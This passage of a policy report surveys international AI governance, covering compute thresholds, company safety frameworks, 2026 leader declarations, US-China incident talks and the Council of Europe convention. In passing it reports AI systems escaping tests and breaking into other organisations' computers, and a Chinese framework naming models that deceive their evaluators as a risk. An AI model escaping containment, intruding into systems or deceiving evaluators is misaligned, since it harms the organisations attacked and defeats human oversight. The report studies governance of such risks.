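The American figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. California's law clearly copied this threshold from the order, since it uses the same number and the same unusual phrase.

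The rest of SB 53 came out of California politics rather than a promise to another country. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups as supporters, and two technology industry groups as opponents. New York's reason to follow was also domestic. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that matching laws in two large states might be harder for the federal government to override.

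EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, weeks after Biden's executive order set one of 10^26. They presumably knew the American figure and chose a lower one. Europe and the United States therefore both use training compute to decide which models to regulate, but their thresholds differ. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have duties in the EU but none in California.

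The legal scholar Jianyun Huang writes in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the EU's AI Act has yet to influence international practice as its supporters hoped. That seems right about governments, but the Act has had more effect on companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed an EU code of practice for complying with it, though Meta refused.

In China, by contrast, regulation depends mainly on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public on the mainland, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express. If it does, regulators can require a security assessment before launch and inspect its training data and algorithms. Publishing a model for download may not count as offering a service. In a non-binding safety framework, a Chinese government committee also lists self-improving models and models that deceive their evaluators as risks,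 and asks developers to check safety during training.

California's law allows for international coordination. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, taking into account the thresholds in international standards. It must also follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. If governments agreed on a common threshold, California could adopt it without anyone ratifying a treaty, though the state legislature would have to act on the agency's recommendation. Trager hopes his system would also work without a treaty.

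Biden's order shows the weakness of this approach, because the United States soon dropped its reporting rule and no other government had a right to object. Even so, two US states restored the threshold within a year and added penalties.

### What companies did with their promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. Each company promised to define a level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Taken literally, this is a conditional limit on training, and no government has yet agreed to anything as strict.

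Twelve of the companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, with results from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored only 52 percent. Companies generally failed to say what capabilities would make them pause development, the part of the Seoul promise that matters most for a training limit.

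The study graded written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The criteria were also stricter than anything the companies had agreed to in Seoul, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke its commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public information to score 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, though some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe in public. A foreign government would also be unable to tell these companies from ones with poor security.

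The G7's reporting framework, known as the Hiroshima process, requires even less. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. G7 ministers reaffirmed their support for it in 2026, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*. The framework makes companies easier to compare, but it carries no penalty for poor or missing answers.

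Governments have also linked their AI safety institutes. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* announced one such partnership, and in November 2024 ten members, including the United States, the UK, the EU and Japan, launched an international network. The institutes have tested models together and compared their methods. This technical work is useful, and governments want to follow standards such as shared tests even without being required to. But the network cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model, and China was not a founding member.

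The main achievement of the voluntary promises may be that lawmakers could build on them. In SB 53, California's legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough. It then required large developers to have frameworks and allowed the state to penalise a company for breaking its own framework. This supports the companies' argument that voluntary standards can be a step towards binding ones.

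The same law also leaves companies a lot of control. Each writes its own framework and may change it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer about to break a promise could therefore relax it first, although the change would be public, and competitors and foreign governments would see it.

### The declarations of 2026

International diplomacy on AI became much busier in 2026, after AI systems escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. On September 21, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The first signatories included Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, the UK or France.

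The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its boldest request is for UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. The signatories did not say what would happen when those states met, and they promised only to explore the idea.

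The Paris call of November 9 was more specific and had fewer government signatories. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with four non-profit groups and 10 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, as BetaKit reported. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, although both companies had signed in Seoul.

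The UK and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on Sabah's list. Japan's prime minister stressed that countries might supervise models in different ways. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement.

Far more governments supported an earlier declaration in the same city. In February 2025, 58 countries signed this broad statement on AI, according to a list from the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025). China signed it, but the United States and the UK did not. The two texts are not fully comparable, because the Paris call came from a smaller online meeting and is still open for signature. But governments seem more willing to endorse general principles than specific duties for their companies.

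In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and neither body deals with military AI. On September 23, 2026, the Security Council heard from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments. The day before the Council meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

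China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which aims to share AI with developing countries, started in July without any major Western democracy. Roytburg counted 29 members, fewer than the 38 in some other reports. Huang would like it to become a treaty body that harmonises safety standards and monitors compliance, beginning with a framework convention and adding protocols later. But Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology, so members may not want a body with strong powers to restrict AI.

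| Initiative | Who takes part | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| September call | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing binding; it asks others to act and UN members to explore a new institution |
| Paris call | Six countries, 10 companies, four non-profit groups | Nothing binding; companies promise testing, warnings and a way to shut systems down |
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members may join the dialogue | Nothing beyond the panel's own reports |
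| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and at least 28 other countries | No safety duty announced |
| US–China incident channel | The United States and China | To set up the channel; they have not said what they must report |

### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first high-level talks on AI dangers in California in 2023. Four people who attended a formal round in Switzerland the next year told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tended to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, both countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

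The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing these talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American and Chinese officials with its ability to break into computer systems. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how this would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

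Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping adopted the idea at their summit in Washington later that week. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), an AFP report, says the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI as well as the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not give a date for the channel to open, define an incident or say what information the two sides would share. Trump also ruled out a slowdown, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

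The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and they have yet to decide what counts as a major operation. In the Chinese state media account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that AI must always remain under human control.

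Trump went a little further on his return, announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of tone for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

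So far, the United States and China have agreed only on things that require them to give up little. Neither is likely to want a computer to start a war on its own, and both gain if a phone call prevents them from mistaking an accident for an attack. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Downs and colleagues would call all of this shallow cooperation, so it is weak evidence about a training cap.

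The incident channel could still be valuable. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that the two sides would only need to admit that they share some vulnerabilities, not trust each other first. Named contacts and an agreed way to classify incidents would help them establish the facts early in a crisis.

Earlier hotlines have a poor record, however. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An AI channel has the additional problem that a company will often know about an incident before its government does. California's law could help, since it allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government, but a report that arrives after 15 days would be too late for most emergencies.

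Mistrust also limits how much more the talks can achieve soon. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls, and China objected. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement might be "near impossible". The 2026 summits did meet the more modest goal she considered enough for now, which was for Trump and Xi to make cooperation politically acceptable by admitting that AI is a risk to both countries.

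### A weak treaty and a strong national order

There is one binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the United States signed on the first day. The convention requires governments to make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its life cycle. It binds only those that ratify it, and American ratification looks unlikely given Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly.

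The convention would do very little about a dangerous training run even if every country ratified it. It sets no compute threshold, exempts national defence, and lets governments exclude activities that protect their national security. It also generally exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. Governments can either apply its rules to private companies or deal with the risks from those companies in some other suitable way.

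Enforcement is also weak. Governments report to a conference of the parties, which discusses how the convention is working, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. No court can rule on a breach, and there is no penalty for one. The convention is high on obligation but low on precision and delegation, the three dimensions that Abbott and colleagues use. A stricter text probably would not have attracted such a wide group of countries. Even so, the convention shows that a treaty is not necessarily stronger than a voluntary standard.

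The US government went much further without any international rule when it forced Anthropic, a frontier developer, to withdraw two models in June 2026. It did not have to convince a panel or a foreign partner, and Anthropic could hardly refuse because its offices and staff are subject to American law. Trump described this approach in September when he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice).

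The order applied to finished models, so it does not directly prove that the US government could enforce a limit on training. But stopping a training run in an American data centre should be easier than recalling a product from customers around the world, provided officials know about the run. Trump also said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces that, more of their computing power will stay in the United States, under the authority of US regulators.

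Supporters of national enforcement can fairly cite this case. China's government has at least as much control over its own companies, so a treaty body would not have to create such power.

Other countries could not rely on that power, though. Their citizens lost access to two models overnight, and their governments had no say in when access returned. They also had no assurance that the US government would act again if the next dangerous model gave the United States a military advantage. An international rule could give them grounds to demand action, but it could not make an American president use the power against a project the president wanted to succeed.
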